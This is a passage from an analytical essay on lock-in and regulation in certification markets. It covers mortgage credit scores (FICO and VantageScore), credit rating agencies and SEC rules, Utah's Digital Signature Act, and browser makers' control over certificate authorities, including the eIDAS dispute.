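The fees changed next. Fannie and Freddie charge more for loans to borrowers with lower scores, and lenders had been required to take 20 points off a VantageScore before looking up the fee. Since 1 October, lenders have used the same table for both scores without the deduction, according to *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore* (Bolivar, 2026). Bolivar also reports that, by Fannie Mae's count, 37% of conventional applications created in its underwriting software in September included a VantageScore.

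Some of the applications in that 37% also included a FICO score, because Pennymac, a large lender, requires both scores on the VantageScore loans it buys from other lenders. This would explain how FICO's chief executive, Will Lansing, could tell investors in November that the company had seen no significant loss of volume.

Still, in October, after four consecutive annual increases, FICO offered lenders who join its "Preferred Program" a price held at $10 through 2027, with FICO 10T included at no extra charge. Competition has so far kept the price from rising for those lenders but has not lowered it. FICO is also moving to setting prices customer by customer. Ehsan points out that nobody outside the company will be able to see these prices, which will make it harder for a regulator to tell whether competition is working.

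On 24 November FHFA, which now operates as US Federal Housing, published target dates for FICO 10T. It plans a pilot in December 2027, a limited rollout in April 2028, and availability to all lenders from September 2028, when Classic FICO retires (Baynes, 2026, *FHFA clears the decks for FICO 10T implementation and Classic FICO retirement*). The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures mortgages for many first-time buyers, will accept both newer models from 1 January 2027. If FHFA keeps to its schedule, lenders will have a choice between two modern scores ten years after Congress asked for competition.

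### The bureaus behind both scores

TransUnion has promised to charge $0.99 for a VantageScore through December 2028. If all three bureaus charged that, a lender who switched from the $10 plan would save about $27 per borrower. Equifax estimated that the rise from $4.95 to $10 could cost the industry about $100 million, which implies roughly 20 million scores a year. At that volume, switching every score to $0.99 would save about $180 million a year.

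In the lock-in inequality, $180 million is P, the yearly premium. At a 5% discount rate, a permanent saving of that size would justify a one-off switching cost of up to $3.6 billion. But the price promise ends three months after Classic FICO is due to retire, and the savings for 2027 and 2028 alone would be about $360 million. The $0.99 price may be an opening discount, as in Shapiro and Varian's model, with the mark-up to follow once lenders have rebuilt their systems. The volume figure also comes from Equifax, which part-owns VantageScore.

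A larger problem is that the competition covers only the score. A lender who chooses VantageScore must still request it from all three bureaus, so each bureau sells a file on every borrower, whichever score the lender uses. FICO's direct licence removes the bureaus' mark-up on the score, but the score is still calculated from their data. The files cost much more than the scores did. In defending its 2025 royalty, FICO said its share was about 15% of the price of a tri-merge report, which it put at between $80 and well over $100. Bolivar reports that brokers were paying more than $200 by January 2026.

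The three-bureau requirement removes the bureaus' reason to compete on price, because every loan needs a file from each of them and a bureau that raises its price loses no mortgage business. If lenders needed only two reports, one bureau would lose each sale, so all three would have a reason to compete. Pulte has called the bureaus "cartel-like", and said in September that his agency was studying both a two-bureau rule and a single report. American Banker's *Pulte's FHFA to ease credit data rule for Fannie, Freddie* (2026) reported that he might announce a change at a mortgage conference on 12 October. He cancelled his in-person appearance, and by late October FHFA was still considering the two-bureau option. The FHA has also kept the three-bureau requirement.

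The bureaus' trade group, the Consumer Data Industry Association, calls three reports "critical to the safety and soundness of the mortgage industry". The group has an interest in the outcome, but the evidence on accuracy gives its argument some weight. If one bureau's file is wrong or lacks a debt, the other two may reveal the error, and taking the middle of three scores limits the damage from one bad file. Under a two-bureau rule, a lender might also leave out whichever file looks worst. *Pennymac adopts VantageScore as bi-merge debate heats up* (Finkelstein, 2026) reports a Bank of America Securities finding that using two reports raises borrowers' scores under either model. If so, a score of 700 would indicate a slightly riskier borrower than it does now.

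The Mortgage Bankers Association, which represents lenders, has a narrower proposal to use one score for borrowers at 700 or above. A single faulty file is less likely to change the decision on borrowers so far above the usual cut-offs, so this would save money with the least loss of protection. It would also make the bureaus compete for a large group of borrowers. The Community Home Lenders of America, a group of smaller lenders, has gone further and asked Fannie and Freddie to study setting up their own scoring companies. That would resemble what GSA eventually did with its contractor identifier, except that these companies would still have to buy the bureaus' files.

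### Whether lenders should choose the score

The chief safety objection is that a lender with two scores to choose from will pick the higher one. Desmond Smith, an executive at the lender United Wholesale Mortgage, has described borrowers with a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708. If the lender used the VantageScore, Fannie and Freddie would have priced the loan as a 688 before October, and now they price it as a 708. The borrower pays less, perhaps rightly, but the same score may not mean the same risk under both models. Pulte attributed the single pricing table to feedback from lenders and consumers, which doesn't show that the risks match. If borrowers scored 708 by one model default more often than those scored 708 by the other, Fannie and Freddie will collect too little for the risk they guarantee.

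A lender can use FICO for borrowers who score lower on VantageScore and VantageScore for the rest. Supporters therefore can't meet the objection by replying that VantageScore doesn't give everyone a higher score. Ali Ault, a loan originator quoted in Once (2026), *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T*, says that people with long credit histories often score lower on it than on Classic FICO.

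Showing both scores is a better answer. Pulte said on 9 September that all securities from Fannie and Freddie would carry a VantageScore as well as a FICO score. An industry source quoted in *Pulte shakes up MBS market with VantageScore announcement* (Baynes, 2026) thought this would reduce gaming, though investors would need time to build the new score into their forecasts. However, the lender's chosen score could still set the fee, even though investors would see both. Also, if every loan needs a FICO score for the security, lenders will have to keep buying from FICO, and VantageScore will add to their costs when it was supposed to replace some of them.

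The FHA's version is stricter in one respect. Lenders may submit more than one score, but the loan must then pass under every model submitted, and all borrowers on a loan must be scored with the same model or models. This stops a lender from submitting both scores and relying on the better result, though it would not, on its own, stop a lender from checking both and submitting only the higher.

Another objection is that VantageScore can score someone after one month of credit, while Classic FICO needs six. Melissa Cohn, a mortgage executive with 44 years in the business, told Once (2026), in *Lenders skeptical as VantageScore shifts mortgage credit rules*, that this carried greater risks and that her company would keep to FICO until someone forced it to change. VantageScore's supporters say it can score about 33 million more adults, including nearly 5 million ready for a mortgage. FICO replies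 that most of the extra applicants would fall below lenders' cut-offs. If FICO is right, accepting a shorter history would help few more people get mortgages but would also add little risk, so its reply weakens the safety objection as much as the case for inclusion.

FICO's strongest argument is that Classic FICO is the only score proven through a severe downturn. Lenders, insurers and the agencies that rate mortgage bonds based their capital rules on its performance in the 2008 crisis, and FICO expects them to require more capital for loans scored by its rival. *Securitized market stepping up preparations for new scores* (Sinnock 2026) reports that by June 2026 the mortgage-bond market was drawing up interim rating policies to use until it had more data. But FICO 10T has the same weakness, since it did not exist in 2008 either. Fannie and Freddie have published historical scores from both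 new models for loans acquired since April 2013. Outsiders can use them to compare how well the models predict defaults in ordinary years and through the pandemic, but neither model has a record on loans made before the 2008 crash.

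## Credit ratings written into financial rules

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. It is roughly like a person's credit score, except that analysts decide it and express it in letters. Moody's scale runs from Aaa down to C, and a bond rated Baa or better counts as "investment grade". Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch use similar scales, where the same threshold is BBB.

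John Moody published the first ratings, for railroad bonds, in 1909 and sold them to investors in a manual. The trade was small, and Moody's never employed more than four people between 1920 and 1935, according to a 1974 report cited in *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* (2021), a history of the SEC's 1975 rule on ratings. Investors bought ratings for more than twenty years before any regulator relied on them.

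### How ratings gained legal force

Bank regulators were the first to write credit ratings into their rules. From 1931 banks had to value their lower-rated bonds at market prices, which could force them to record a loss. From 1936 they could not buy "speculative" bonds, those below investment grade, and regulators used "recognized rating manuals" to identify them. In 1951 the association of state insurance regulators began grading insurers' bonds to decide how much capital each insurer needed, with Baa as the cutoff.

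The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rewrote its capital rule for brokers in June 1975, after a wave of brokerage failures. A bond's rating now helped determine how much of its value a broker could count as capital. To keep brokers from setting up a friendly agency to grade their own bonds, the SEC accepted ratings only from a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization". The rule didn't name any agencies, but an SEC letter in March 1976 made clear that the term meant Moody's, S&P and Fitch.

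According to *Sowing the Seeds*, SEC staff at the time privately doubted the reliability of the ratings and argued for using the bonds' market prices. The SEC also never defined its new category. The Congressional Research Service (2024) sums up its approach as "we know it when we see it". The SEC had admitted four more agencies by 2000, but mergers absorbed all of them, leaving only the original three at the end of that year. In 2006 Congress made the SEC publish its criteria, and by March 2024 there were ten recognised agencies.

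### What a rating was worth

The capital rule requires a broker to keep enough liquid assets to meet its obligations. Before counting its bonds, the broker must reduce their value by a percentage called a "haircut". Suppose the haircut is 5% for investment-grade bonds and 15% for the rest. A broker with $10 million of a company's bonds can count $9.5 million if they are investment grade and $8.5 million if they are not. The better rating frees $1 million of the broker's capital. If that capital costs 8% a year, the rating saves the broker $80,000 a year, or 0.8% of the value of the bonds.

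The broker would therefore accept a yield up to 0.8 percentage points lower on the better-rated bond, even if it thought both bonds equally risky. The issuer then pays less interest, so it has a reason to pay an agency for the rating. Buyers not covered by the rule would reduce that saving, since they gain nothing from the smaller haircut.

Other rules simply limited what institutions could buy. Money market funds hold short-term debt, and savers treat them almost like cash. The SEC eventually required that 97% of such a fund's securities carry a top short-term rating, so a $1 billion fund could put no more than $30 million into anything lower. A bank could no longer buy a bond once the bond's rating fell from the lowest Baa grade to the highest Ba grade.

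### The regulatory-licence argument

In *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999), law professor Frank Partnoy called this legal benefit a "regulatory license". He was arguing against the usual view that rating agencies survive only as long as investors trust their judgment.

1. A rule attaches a legal benefit to a rating, such as a smaller haircut or permission to buy.
2. Only recognised agencies can confer the benefit, and the SEC recognises few of them.
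3. Issuers therefore pay for ratings to get the benefit, whether or not investors find the ratings informative.
4. An agency that becomes less accurate keeps its customers, because the benefit doesn't depend on accuracy.

The agencies can therefore spend less on analysis, or grade more generously, without losing business. The first two premises describe the law between 1975 and 2006 fairly well. The fourth is the most doubtful, because if investors stopped believing an agency altogether, it might lose its recognition, or the rules might change. But the agencies gave Enron investment-grade ratings until shortly before its bankruptcy in 2001, and the rules stayed the same for years afterwards.

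The main rival explanation does not depend on regulation. Moody's began charging bond issuers instead of investors in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974, perhaps because cheap photocopying had made manuals hard to sell. An agency paid by the company it grades has a reason to please it. In the 2000s, the agencies rated securities backed by pools of subprime mortgages, which had a short history, and their models badly underestimated how many of the loans could default together. The financial historian Richard Sylla regards the SEC's 1975 designation as a minor detail.

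### Evidence that separates the explanations

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash, reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated Aaa in 2006 were eventually downgraded. Ratings of ordinary corporate bonds held up far better, although the same agencies issued them, the bond issuers paid for them and they carried similar legal benefits. So neither the legal benefits nor issuer payment can explain the failure of the mortgage ratings alone, and the difficulty of rating the new products must account for much of it. The legal benefits probably made the failure larger. The commission found that some investors were obliged to use the ratings and that some capital rules depended on them.

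A cleaner test came in 2003, when the SEC recognised a fourth agency, the Canadian firm DBRS. Recognition changed the legal weight of its ratings but gave investors no new information about the companies it rated. Darren Kisgen and Philip Strahan found in a 2010 study that bond yields then moved in the direction of the DBRS rating. A DBRS rating one notch better than the other agencies' was associated with a yield about 0.39 percentage points lower. This supports the third premise, that issuers gain from the legal benefit itself, but it doesn't show that ratings become less accurate.

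*Did Government Regulations Lower Credit Rating Quality?* (Behr, Kisgen and Taillard, 2014) tested whether Moody's ratings became less accurate after the SEC's rule. It compared the ratings in force at the end of May 1975 with those issued between July 1975 and December 1978, following both groups to the end of 1987. Among companies with the same grade, those rated after the rule defaulted more often, especially the smaller ones, whose failures would embarrass Moody's less. In the published version, *Did Government Regulations Lead to Inflated Credit Ratings?*, companies first rated Baa after the rule were 19% more likely to fall to speculative grade.

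Moody's had been charging issuers for five years by then, so its own switch to charging them can't explain the difference. The comparison is imperfect because the first group includes long-established borrowers, while the second consists of newly rated companies, which may be riskier in ways a letter grade misses. But that problem should appear whatever dividing year the researchers choose, and they did not find similar results when they tried false dates.

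Other studies point to issuer payment as the cause of poorer ratings. A 2012 study, summarised by Behr and colleagues, found that S&P's ratings rose to match Moody's after S&P began charging issuers in 1974. Two other studies found that investor-paid ratings are more accurate than issuer-paid ones. The quality of ratings from Egan-Jones, a small agency then paid by investors, did not decline when the SEC recognised it.

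The Egan-Jones result suggests that a licence does most harm when the rated company is also the customer. An issuer wants a high grade and, if a rule guarantees the grade's value, has little reason to care whether it is right. Investors who pay for ratings still want them to be accurate, even if the ratings carry legal weight. Egan-Jones is one small firm, so this reading is reasonable but not settled. The studies also don't support Partnoy's claim that ratings have little or no informational value. A 19% higher chance of downgrade makes a Baa grade less reliable, but the grade is still informative.

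The owners of DUNS and the FICO score gained from adoption through the fees they billed. A rating agency can instead keep its fee the same and gain by doing less careful work or by winning customers with generous ratings. P in the lock-in inequality would then have to include the losses that bad ratings cause, which a regulator cannot see on a bill. The issuer who pays the fee won't complain about a rating that is too high, and the losses may stay hidden for years, until the bonds default.

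### Taking ratings out of the rules

White, an economist, told the Senate in 2009 that regulators should stop giving ratings the force of law. Congress largely agreed, and Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 ordered federal agencies to replace references to credit ratings in their rules with other standards of creditworthiness. Partnoy (2017) examined the results in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*

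Bank regulators did the most to reduce reliance on credit ratings. A bank must now determine for itself that a bond's issuer has "an adequate capacity to meet financial commitments" for as long as it expects to hold the bond. It may consider ratings, but it must also document other evidence, such as market prices. Credit unions received similar guidance. The SEC dropped the 97% test for money market funds, whose boards must now determine that each security carries "minimal credit risks". The boards consider the issuer's finances, sources of cash, ability to survive a shock and competitive position.

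Under the new standards, a fund that competes on yield has a reason to judge its own holdings leniently, and an examiner needs far longer to check a board's reasoning than a letter grade. Partnoy prefers market measures such as the price of insuring a bond against default, which he and two colleagues found reflects news significantly faster than ratings do. But in 2006 market prices also implied little risk in mortgages, so a rule based on them would have been too lenient then as well.

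Many references to credit ratings survived Section 939A, which did not apply to state law or the international standards for bank capital. Federal statutes still require investment-grade ratings from two agencies for some highway and water projects. In 2016, six years after Congress told agencies to remove such references, the Federal Communications Commission adopted a new rule with a cut-off at BBB-.

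It is unclear whether ratings improved. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, in a 2015 study that Partnoy cites, found that after the Act the agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings, and that investors learned less from their downgrades. The researchers suggested that heavier regulation had made the agencies defensive. The same Act also increased the agencies' legal exposure, so the study can't isolate the effect of removing the licences.

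### Why investors kept using them

Investors had copied the rating requirements into their own policies, which section 939A did not cover. In 2016 Los Angeles County adopted a schedule of minimum ratings for the investments it could buy. CalPERS, California's pension fund for public employees, began relying more on ratings in late 2015 and accepted only those from Moody's, S&P and Fitch. Some bond indexes and many fund mandates also shut out smaller agencies, according to an opinion piece in Open Banker.

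Partnoy attributes this to four decades of regulation. Every institution would have to rewrite its own policy, and none would gain much by going first. He points out that Moody's shares rose about 355% between the signing of the Act and January 2017, against 112% for the S&P 500 index. The same facts could also mean that investors value the ratings and would have used them without any rule.

Current law explains only part of investors' preference for three agencies. The SEC registers agencies separately for each of five categories of rating, and several of the ten agencies aren't registered for all five. But DBRS and KBRA, another mid-sized agency, were registered for all five at the end of 2023, like the big three, according to the SEC (2025). The 1975 rule can't fully explain the preference either. The 1974 report cited in *Sowing the Seeds* estimated that in about 1970, 60% of bonds by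 value had ratings from both Moody's and S&P, 35% from Moody's alone, and 5% from S&P alone. The SEC's rule protected an existing dominance and probably prolonged it by keeping newcomers out for 25 years.

The SEC counted 2.1 million outstanding ratings at the end of 2023. S&P had issued 50% of them, Moody's 32% and Fitch 12%. Their combined share of 94% was down from 98.8% in 2007, and they took 92% of the industry's revenue. Government bonds, mostly municipal, make up three-quarters of all ratings and raise the three agencies' combined share, which is about 79% without them. Their share is lowest for insurance companies, at 59%, because one smaller agency specialises in them. It is 67% for securities backed by assets such as loans, the kind of product that the big three misjudged before 2008. Part of the smaller agencies' third of that category comes from DBRS reclassifying many ratings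 in 2023 that it had previously counted under government bonds.

The licence still has the most force in insurance. State regulators use ratings to set insurers' capital requirements, and these ratings can be private letters that only the issuer and a few investors see. The Structured Finance Association's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025) calls these letters critical to the calculation. Outsiders cannot compare a private rating with what happens to the loan, so an inaccurate one does little damage to the agency's reputation. According to Stenlund's *Kreditvärdering växer snabbt under boomen* (2026), Egan-Jones issued more than 3,200 private ratings in 2025 with about 25 analysts, or roughly one per analyst every two working days. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, had warned that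 ratings of private loans may be "systemically" inflated.

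## Certificate authorities and the browsers that police them

The market for credit ratings developed before the rules did. Utah tried the reverse with certificate authorities, which vouch for who holds a cryptographic key. Its Digital Signature Act, signed in March 1995, offered authorities a state licence when only a handful of them existed. Almost nobody used it, and today browser makers decide which authorities to trust.

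### How a website certificate works

A browser connecting to an online shop needs to verify that it has reached the shop and not an impostor. Encryption alone can't do this. As Froomkin (1996) explains in *The Essential Role of Trusted Third Parties in Electronic Commerce*, an impostor can send a customer his own key and claim that it belongs to the shop, so someone the customer already trusts has to vouch for the key.

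1. The site's operator generates two matching keys. The private key stays on the site's server, and the public key can go to anyone. Anyone with the public key can check a signature made with the private key, but cannot work out the private key from it.
2. The operator sends the public key and the site's address to a certificate authority and proves control of the address, for example by posting a code that the authority chose. A "domain validated" certificate requires no more than this. For "organisation validated" and "extended validation" certificates, the authority also checks the legal entity behind the site.
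3. The authority puts the address, the public key and an expiry date into a certificate. It runs the contents through a hash function, which turns text of any length into a short digest, and signs the digest with its own private key. If anyone alters the certificate, the digest changes and the signature no longer matches.
4. The authority usually signs with an intermediate key, which has its own certificate signed by a root key. Nobody vouches for the root. The browser accepts it because the maker of the browser or operating system has put it on a list called a root store.
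5. The browser follows the signatures from the site's certificate up to a root on its list. It also checks the address, the expiry date and that the server really holds the private key. Since 2018 Chrome has also required proof that the certificate appears in public logs, where a site's owner can spot a certificate they never asked for.
6. If someone steals the private key, the authority revokes the certificate, which means declaring it invalid before it expires.

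Revocation is the least reliable step. A browser that asks the authority about each certificate loads pages more slowly and tells the authority which site the person is visiting. If the authority doesn't answer, browsers have usually loaded the page anyway.

Another weakness is that any authority on the list of roots can issue a certificate for any website. Even if a bank buys its certificate from the most careful authority, browsers will still accept one for the bank's address from the most careless one on the list. Every site therefore depends on whoever decides which authorities stay on it.

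### Utah's licence

Utah's legislators expected ordinary people to hold certificates and use them to sign contracts over the internet. *Misplaced Priorities* (Biddle, 1996) describes their scheme, in which a state agency would act as the top authority and license private ones. A licensed authority had to employ competent staff, pass a yearly audit and, unless it was a bank, post a bond or letter of credit. Unlicensed authorities could still operate, so the main attraction of a licence was a safe harbour.

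The safe harbour was generous. A licensed authority that had followed the Act owed nothing for a forged signature. If it had failed to check a fact properly, it owed no more than the limit it had written into the certificate. The key's holder had no such cap. If a thief guessed a customer's weak password, took over her key and signed for $50,000 of goods, she could owe the whole sum because she had been careless. If instead the authority had carelessly given the thief a certificate in her name, with a stated limit of $1,000, the seller could recover at most $1,000 from the authority.

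The burden of proof also favoured the authority and the seller. Courts had to presume that a signature matching a licensed certificate was the holder's own. According to FindLaw's *Public Key Infrastructures and “Digital Signature” Legislation*, a victim needed "clear and convincing evidence" to overcome the presumption, while someone disputing a signature on paper only had to deny it. The holder of a stolen credit card generally risked $50, but one commentator said that someone who chose a poor password for a digital signature could lose her house.

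Each way of assigning fraud losses posed a problem for the drafters. A holder who bears none of the loss has little reason to guard the key. Certificates become very expensive if the authority insures every transaction, and are hardly worth checking if the seller bears the loss. Credit card companies and shops had already found a way around this by absorbing most fraud as a cost of business.

Other states copied Utah's law before anyone had tried it. By April 1996 at least nine had passed or actively considered digital signature laws, five of them working from bills modelled directly on Utah's. That October Froomkin noted that no authority had yet qualified for the safe harbour. According to a mailing-list message by Jueneman (1997), an engineer at the software company Novell, the first licence went to Digital Signature Trust, a subsidiary of a Utah bank, and took effect on 19 November 1997,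 when the Act was 32 months old.

A New York company, CertCo, supplied the root for Utah's system under a deal worth nearly $50,000 and hoped to sell similar work to other states, according to Nextgov's *CertCo Leverages Utah Digital Signature Deal* (1997). Its legal counsel, Alan Asay, had been the Act's principal drafter. This connection is weak evidence of capture, because CertCo became a separate company only in December 1996, long after the Act was signed, and nothing on record suggests that Asay wrote the law with such a contract in view.

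### Why the Act failed

In *Legislating Market Winners* (1997), Biddle argued that laws like Utah's enshrined a business model that the market would not have produced. Melling, in *Washington's Electronic Authentication Act*, replied that a legislature could avoid this by writing default rules that people could change by contract. That would answer part of the complaint, but Utah's Act made some rules mandatory. For example, no contract could limit a certificate holder's duty to compensate the authority for losses caused by the holder's false statements.

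By early 2001 it was clear that there was little demand for these certificates. *The Emperor's New Clothes* (Winn, 2001) put the number of internet contracts formed in reliance on them at "trivially small in number, if not actually zero". It cites a report that VeriSign, the leading American authority, had supplied financial institutions with more than 25,000 certificates for servers since 1998 but only about 345 for users. Businesses that traded regularly had little need for them because they could agree in advance on how to identify each other, and shoppers had credit cards. *Utah's PKI experiment* (Udell, 2002) called digital IDs "stillborn" because online shops did not want to make customers register for one.

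The head of Digital Signature Trust told Congress that conflicting state laws would slow adoption, Government Technology reported. Those laws can't be the main reason adoption was slow, because website certificates spread through the same states at the same time. The liability rules probably weren't decisive either, since few people got as far as considering them, though they would have mattered more if the scheme had been popular.

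In 2000 Utah stopped requiring its agency to act as an authority, and a federal law gave legal force to electronic signatures whatever technology produced them. In *Erasing the Digital Signature Law*, Windley (2005), a former chief information officer of the state, saw no harm in a plan to repeal the Act, because nobody was using it. The governor signed the repeal on 10 March 2006, and National Notary Association's *UT Senate Bill 20* attributes it to the Act's commitment to one technology as well as the lack of users. Repeal was easy because no agency or business had built much around the licence, which kept the switching cost, S in the lock-in inequality, close to zero.

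### The rules that browser makers wrote

Website certificates succeeded partly because shoppers didn't have to do anything. The shop bought a certificate, and the browser checked it. But this left browser makers to decide which root certificates to trust, a decision Utah had wanted to give to a state agency.

Browser makers now decide which certificate authorities to trust through root programs. The main programs are run by Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. An authority applying to one must pass regular outside audits, usually against criteria written by an accountants' body or by the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). It must also follow the Baseline Requirements of the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body in which authorities and browser makers vote. The root programs make these requirements binding by citing them.

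A browser maker can also add its own rules without a vote. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) limits each authority to two root certificates from September 2027 and removes roots whose keys are more than 15 years old, after a transition. From March 2027, every type of certificate that Chrome accepts must be available through an automated system. If Google changes the policy while an authority's application is under review, the authority must recheck its compliance and resubmit.

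Google says it exercises its enforcement powers at its "sole discretion". The most severe sanction is removal from the root store. A removed authority can still sell certificates, but few customers will want them because visitors to their sites will see a warning page.

### What removal costs

The first major removal came in 2011, after attackers broke into the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates. One of them, for Google's sites, was used to spy on the email of about 300,000 people, nearly all in Iran. Browser makers removed DigiNotar within days of the discovery, and it went bankrupt the same month.

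Dutch government websites also used DigiNotar's certificates, so an immediate block would have shut citizens out of public services. For *EU Policies Meet Global Practices*, a University of Luxembourg study, Dikshit, Hölzmer and colleagues interviewed an expert who recalled that the government had to rely on Microsoft's goodwill to delay the block.

Symantec became one of the world's biggest certificate authorities after buying VeriSign's certificate business in 2010. In 2017 Google's engineers concluded that it had let partner companies issue at least 30,000 certificates without proper checks. Symantec said the number was 127. Symantec was too large to cut off at once, so Google phased out its certificates in stages, and Chrome stopped accepting the last of them in October 2018, about a year and a half after the first announcement. Meanwhile, Symantec sold the business to a rival, DigiCert,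 for $950 million in cash and a stake in DigiCert. Symantec's customers had to replace their certificates or lose visitors, though they had done nothing wrong.

In June 2024, Google (2024) announced that Chrome would reject certificates issued from 12 November by Entrust, a long-established authority. Older certificates would work until they expired. Entrust had not suffered a break-in, but Google cited years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. Google's policy requires an authority's value to Chrome users to exceed the risk of keeping it, and Google judged that Entrust no longer met that test. Chrome can separate new certificates from old ones because public logs record when each was issued. A company that still trusts Entrust can override the block on its own computers, according to Google's notice to the industry.

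Google used the same method in 2025 against Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. Certificates they issued before the end of July were unaffected, according to SecurityWeek's *Chrome to Distrust Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock Certificates* (2025).

When browsers reject only certificates issued after a cut-off date, visitors avoid most of the warnings but are exposed for longer. Certificates could last up to 398 days at the time, so one that Entrust issued the day before its cut-off could work until mid-December 2025. That delay is reasonable when an authority is slow and disorganised, but it would be dangerous if the authority's keys had been stolen.

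Google measures an authority's value mainly by how much Chrome users rely on its certificates, so a large authority can do more wrong before the risk outweighs its value. Symantec's case suggests that a large authority can still lose browsers' trust, but that it gets a longer timetable and a chance to sell the business.

### Free certificates and shorter lives

Website operators used to pay an authority every year for even the simplest certificate. In 2015 the non-profit Let's Encrypt began issuing free domain-validated certificates, using software that automatically proves control of the domain and installs the certificate. Let's Encrypt now dominates the market for domain-validated certificates, according to Dikshit and colleagues, while commercial authorities still issue most of the certificates that name an organisation.

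Free certificates weaken lock-in. Certificates from different authorities follow the same format, and a site that uses the common automation protocol can often switch authorities by editing a few settings. S is therefore tiny for a single site, and an authority that tried price increases like FICO's on basic certificates would quickly lose its customers. It can charge more for identity checks, customer support and managing thousands of certificates at once.

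Browser makers also influenced the price of identity checks. Browsers once showed a green bar for sites with extended validation, which gave companies a visible reason to pay for it. Studies found that the bar did little for users, though Dikshit and colleagues call these findings contested. By 2020 all major browsers had removed such indicators, so a site with the authorities' most expensive certificate looked the same to shoppers as a site with a free one.

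The sharpest conflict has been over how long a certificate may last. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019) would have cut the maximum from 825 days to about a year. All seven browser makers that voted supported it, but it also needed two-thirds of the authorities' votes, and they rejected it 20 to 11. A few months later Apple announced that its software would reject certificates issued from September 2020 that lasted more than 398 days. Other browser makers followed, and the authorities had to comply with nearly the same limit they had voted down.

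CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), proposed by Apple, cuts the maximum certificate lifetime in steps, to 200 days in March 2026, 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. It passed in April 2025. The browser makers voted 4 to 0 for it, and the certificate authorities 25 to 0 with five abstentions. Of the authorities that had opposed the 2019 measure, six voted for this one and three abstained.

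Stephen Davidson of DigiCert called the debate "hotly contested" in *TLS Certificate Lifetimes Will Officially Reduce to 47 Days* (2025), so the near-unanimous vote doesn't prove that the authorities had been persuaded. Automation had become far more common since 2019, which made short certificate lifetimes more practical. The authorities had also learned that a browser maker could impose a limit without their agreement.

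The first argument for shorter certificate lifetimes is that revocation is unreliable. If a thief steals a site's key at a random moment and browsers never receive the revocation, the key stays useful for half the certificate's lifetime on average, which is 199 days under the old limit and about 24 under the new one. A certificate also records who controlled a domain on the day of the check, so it becomes less reliable as domains change hands. The Forum's ballot adds that shorter lifetimes would make it faster to replace a weak encryption method.

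Operators will have to renew certificates about eight times a year instead of once, and most will need software to do it. TWCA, a Taiwanese authority that abstained, warned that websites unable to automate might give up encryption, according to AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days*. It reasoned that browsers show a much harsher warning for an expired certificate than for a site with no certificate.

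Shorter certificate lifetimes will also give browser makers less reason to hesitate before removing even a large authority. Under the 47-day limit, the last certificates from a removed authority will expire within seven weeks of the cut-off, and customers with automated renewal can switch to another authority in an afternoon.

### Europe's attempt to bring the state back in

An industry expert told Dikshit and colleagues that the DigiNotar case was the reason for eIDAS, the EU's 2014 regulation on electronic identity and trust services. Under eIDAS, national supervisors approve certificate authorities, which undergo an audit at least every two years. An approved authority can issue a "qualified" website certificate naming the legal entity behind a site. Few websites bought one, because browsers gave it no special treatment.

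In 2021 the European Commission proposed requiring browsers to recognise these certificates and show the owner's identity in a user-friendly way. This became Article 45 of the revised regulation, adopted in 2024. The dispute over it peaked in 2023, after a draft leaked from the closing negotiations. More than 500 scientists signed an open letter against it, and Mozilla ran a public campaign.

Their main fear was interception, and the argument depended on four steps:

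1. A government gets an approved authority to issue a certificate for, say, an email service, using a key that the government controls.
2. The government places its own computers between the service and its users.
3. Browsers have to accept the certificate, because the law says so.
4. When somebody discovers the deception, browser makers cannot remove the authority without breaking the law.

The first two steps were plausible, since DigiNotar's attackers had done much the same thing. Public logs would probably expose the false certificate. But the leaked draft would also have stopped browser makers from setting security requirements beyond ETSI's, and ETSI's standard did not require the logs. Critics added that showing a company's name would not protect shoppers, just as the green address bar had not.

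The European authorities and their supporters replied that private American organisations were deciding whom Europeans could trust. Bozho, a Bulgarian member of parliament with a technical background, took this argument seriously in *eIDAS 2.0, QWACs And The Security Of The Web*, although he criticised the draft regulation. He objected that Mozilla reserved the right not to explain why it accepted or refused a certificate authority. He found the process in Brussels no more open, because EU rules barred him from seeing the negotiating drafts.

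Bozho's figures weaken the claim that browsers shut Europeans out. Of 146 certificates on the EU's lists for this purpose, 115 were already in at least one root store. He also notes that Mozilla had removed a French authority, Certinomis, over concerns he considered legitimate, yet it was still on the EU's approved list. A supervisor's audit evidently missed something that mattered to browser makers.

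Supporters of Article 45 also complain that browser makers compete with the companies they judge. Google runs the Chrome root program and owns a certificate authority, Google Trust Services, that issues free certificates. Entrust, which backed the European law and questioned the legality of browser makers' decisions, later lost its place in Chrome's store. This looks suspicious, but Mozilla, which has no certificate business to protect, stopped trusting Entrust's new certificates soon afterwards. Agreement between separate root programs is the best available check on Google's motives, though it would be stronger with more programs. Only four browser makers voted in 2025, down from seven in 2019.

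The final law left browser makers with most of their power. Under a new Article 45a, they can take precautions against a certificate if they have substantiated security concerns, but they must report these concerns in writing to the Commission and the national supervisor. If the supervisor investigates and leaves the certificate's status intact, it asks the browser maker to lift the precautions. Google's policy does not provide for this kind of outside review.

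The technical rules then removed much of what the critics had feared. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2527* (2025), which applies from 6 January 2027, affirms browser makers' freedom to protect web traffic with the technology they think best. It adopts an ETSI standard that allows two forms of qualified certificate. The first secures the connection itself, but only if the issuing authority is in the browser's root store as well as on an EU list, so the browser maker can still refuse the authority. The second attaches the owner's legal identity but plays no part in the encryption, which relies on an ordinary certificate. The third step of the interception argument therefore fails in both cases.

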